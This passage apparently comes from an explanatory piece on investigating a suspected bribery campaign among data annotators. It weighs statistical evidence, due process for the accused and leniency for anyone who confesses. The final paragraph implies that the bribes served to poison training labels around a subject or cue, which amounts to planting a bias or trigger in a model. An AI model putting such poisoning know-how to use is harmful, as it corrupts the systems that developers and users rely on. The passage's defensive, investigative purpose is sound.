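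The supplier should warn its other clients about the accounts as soon as the sample shows a problem, since the same people may have worked on their projects. Clients could then compare account numbers, dates and subjects, and notice a campaign that each would miss alone. They don't need the annotators' names for this, and passing on names before anyone has decided the case could make an innocent person lose work across the whole industry.

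The sample is much weaker evidence about each individual than about the group, because it contains only about 50 labels from each account. An honest annotator would disagree with the experts on about six or seven of those labels, and on 13 or more about 1% of the time. Among eight honest annotators, the chance that at least one would have 13 or more disagreements is about 8%. Before deciding about one person, the developer should have experts relabel more of that person's work.

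A shared wallet can also have an innocent explanation, such as a family with one bank account. The annotators should receive the disputed pairs and the instructions that applied at the time, and have a chance to explain their choices to whoever decides the case. That person should not be the one who ran the investigation. Until that decision, the supplier can withhold new tasks but should pay for work already done.

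If the explanation holds up, the supplier should restore the account and correct its record, and the developer can return the labels to the dataset. If it doesn't, the supplier can close the account and check every earlier project it worked on. An annotator who admits taking a bribe may be the only person who can say which subject the briber cared about or what cue to test for, so promising leniency in return for that information could help the developer more than dismissing the annotator immediately.
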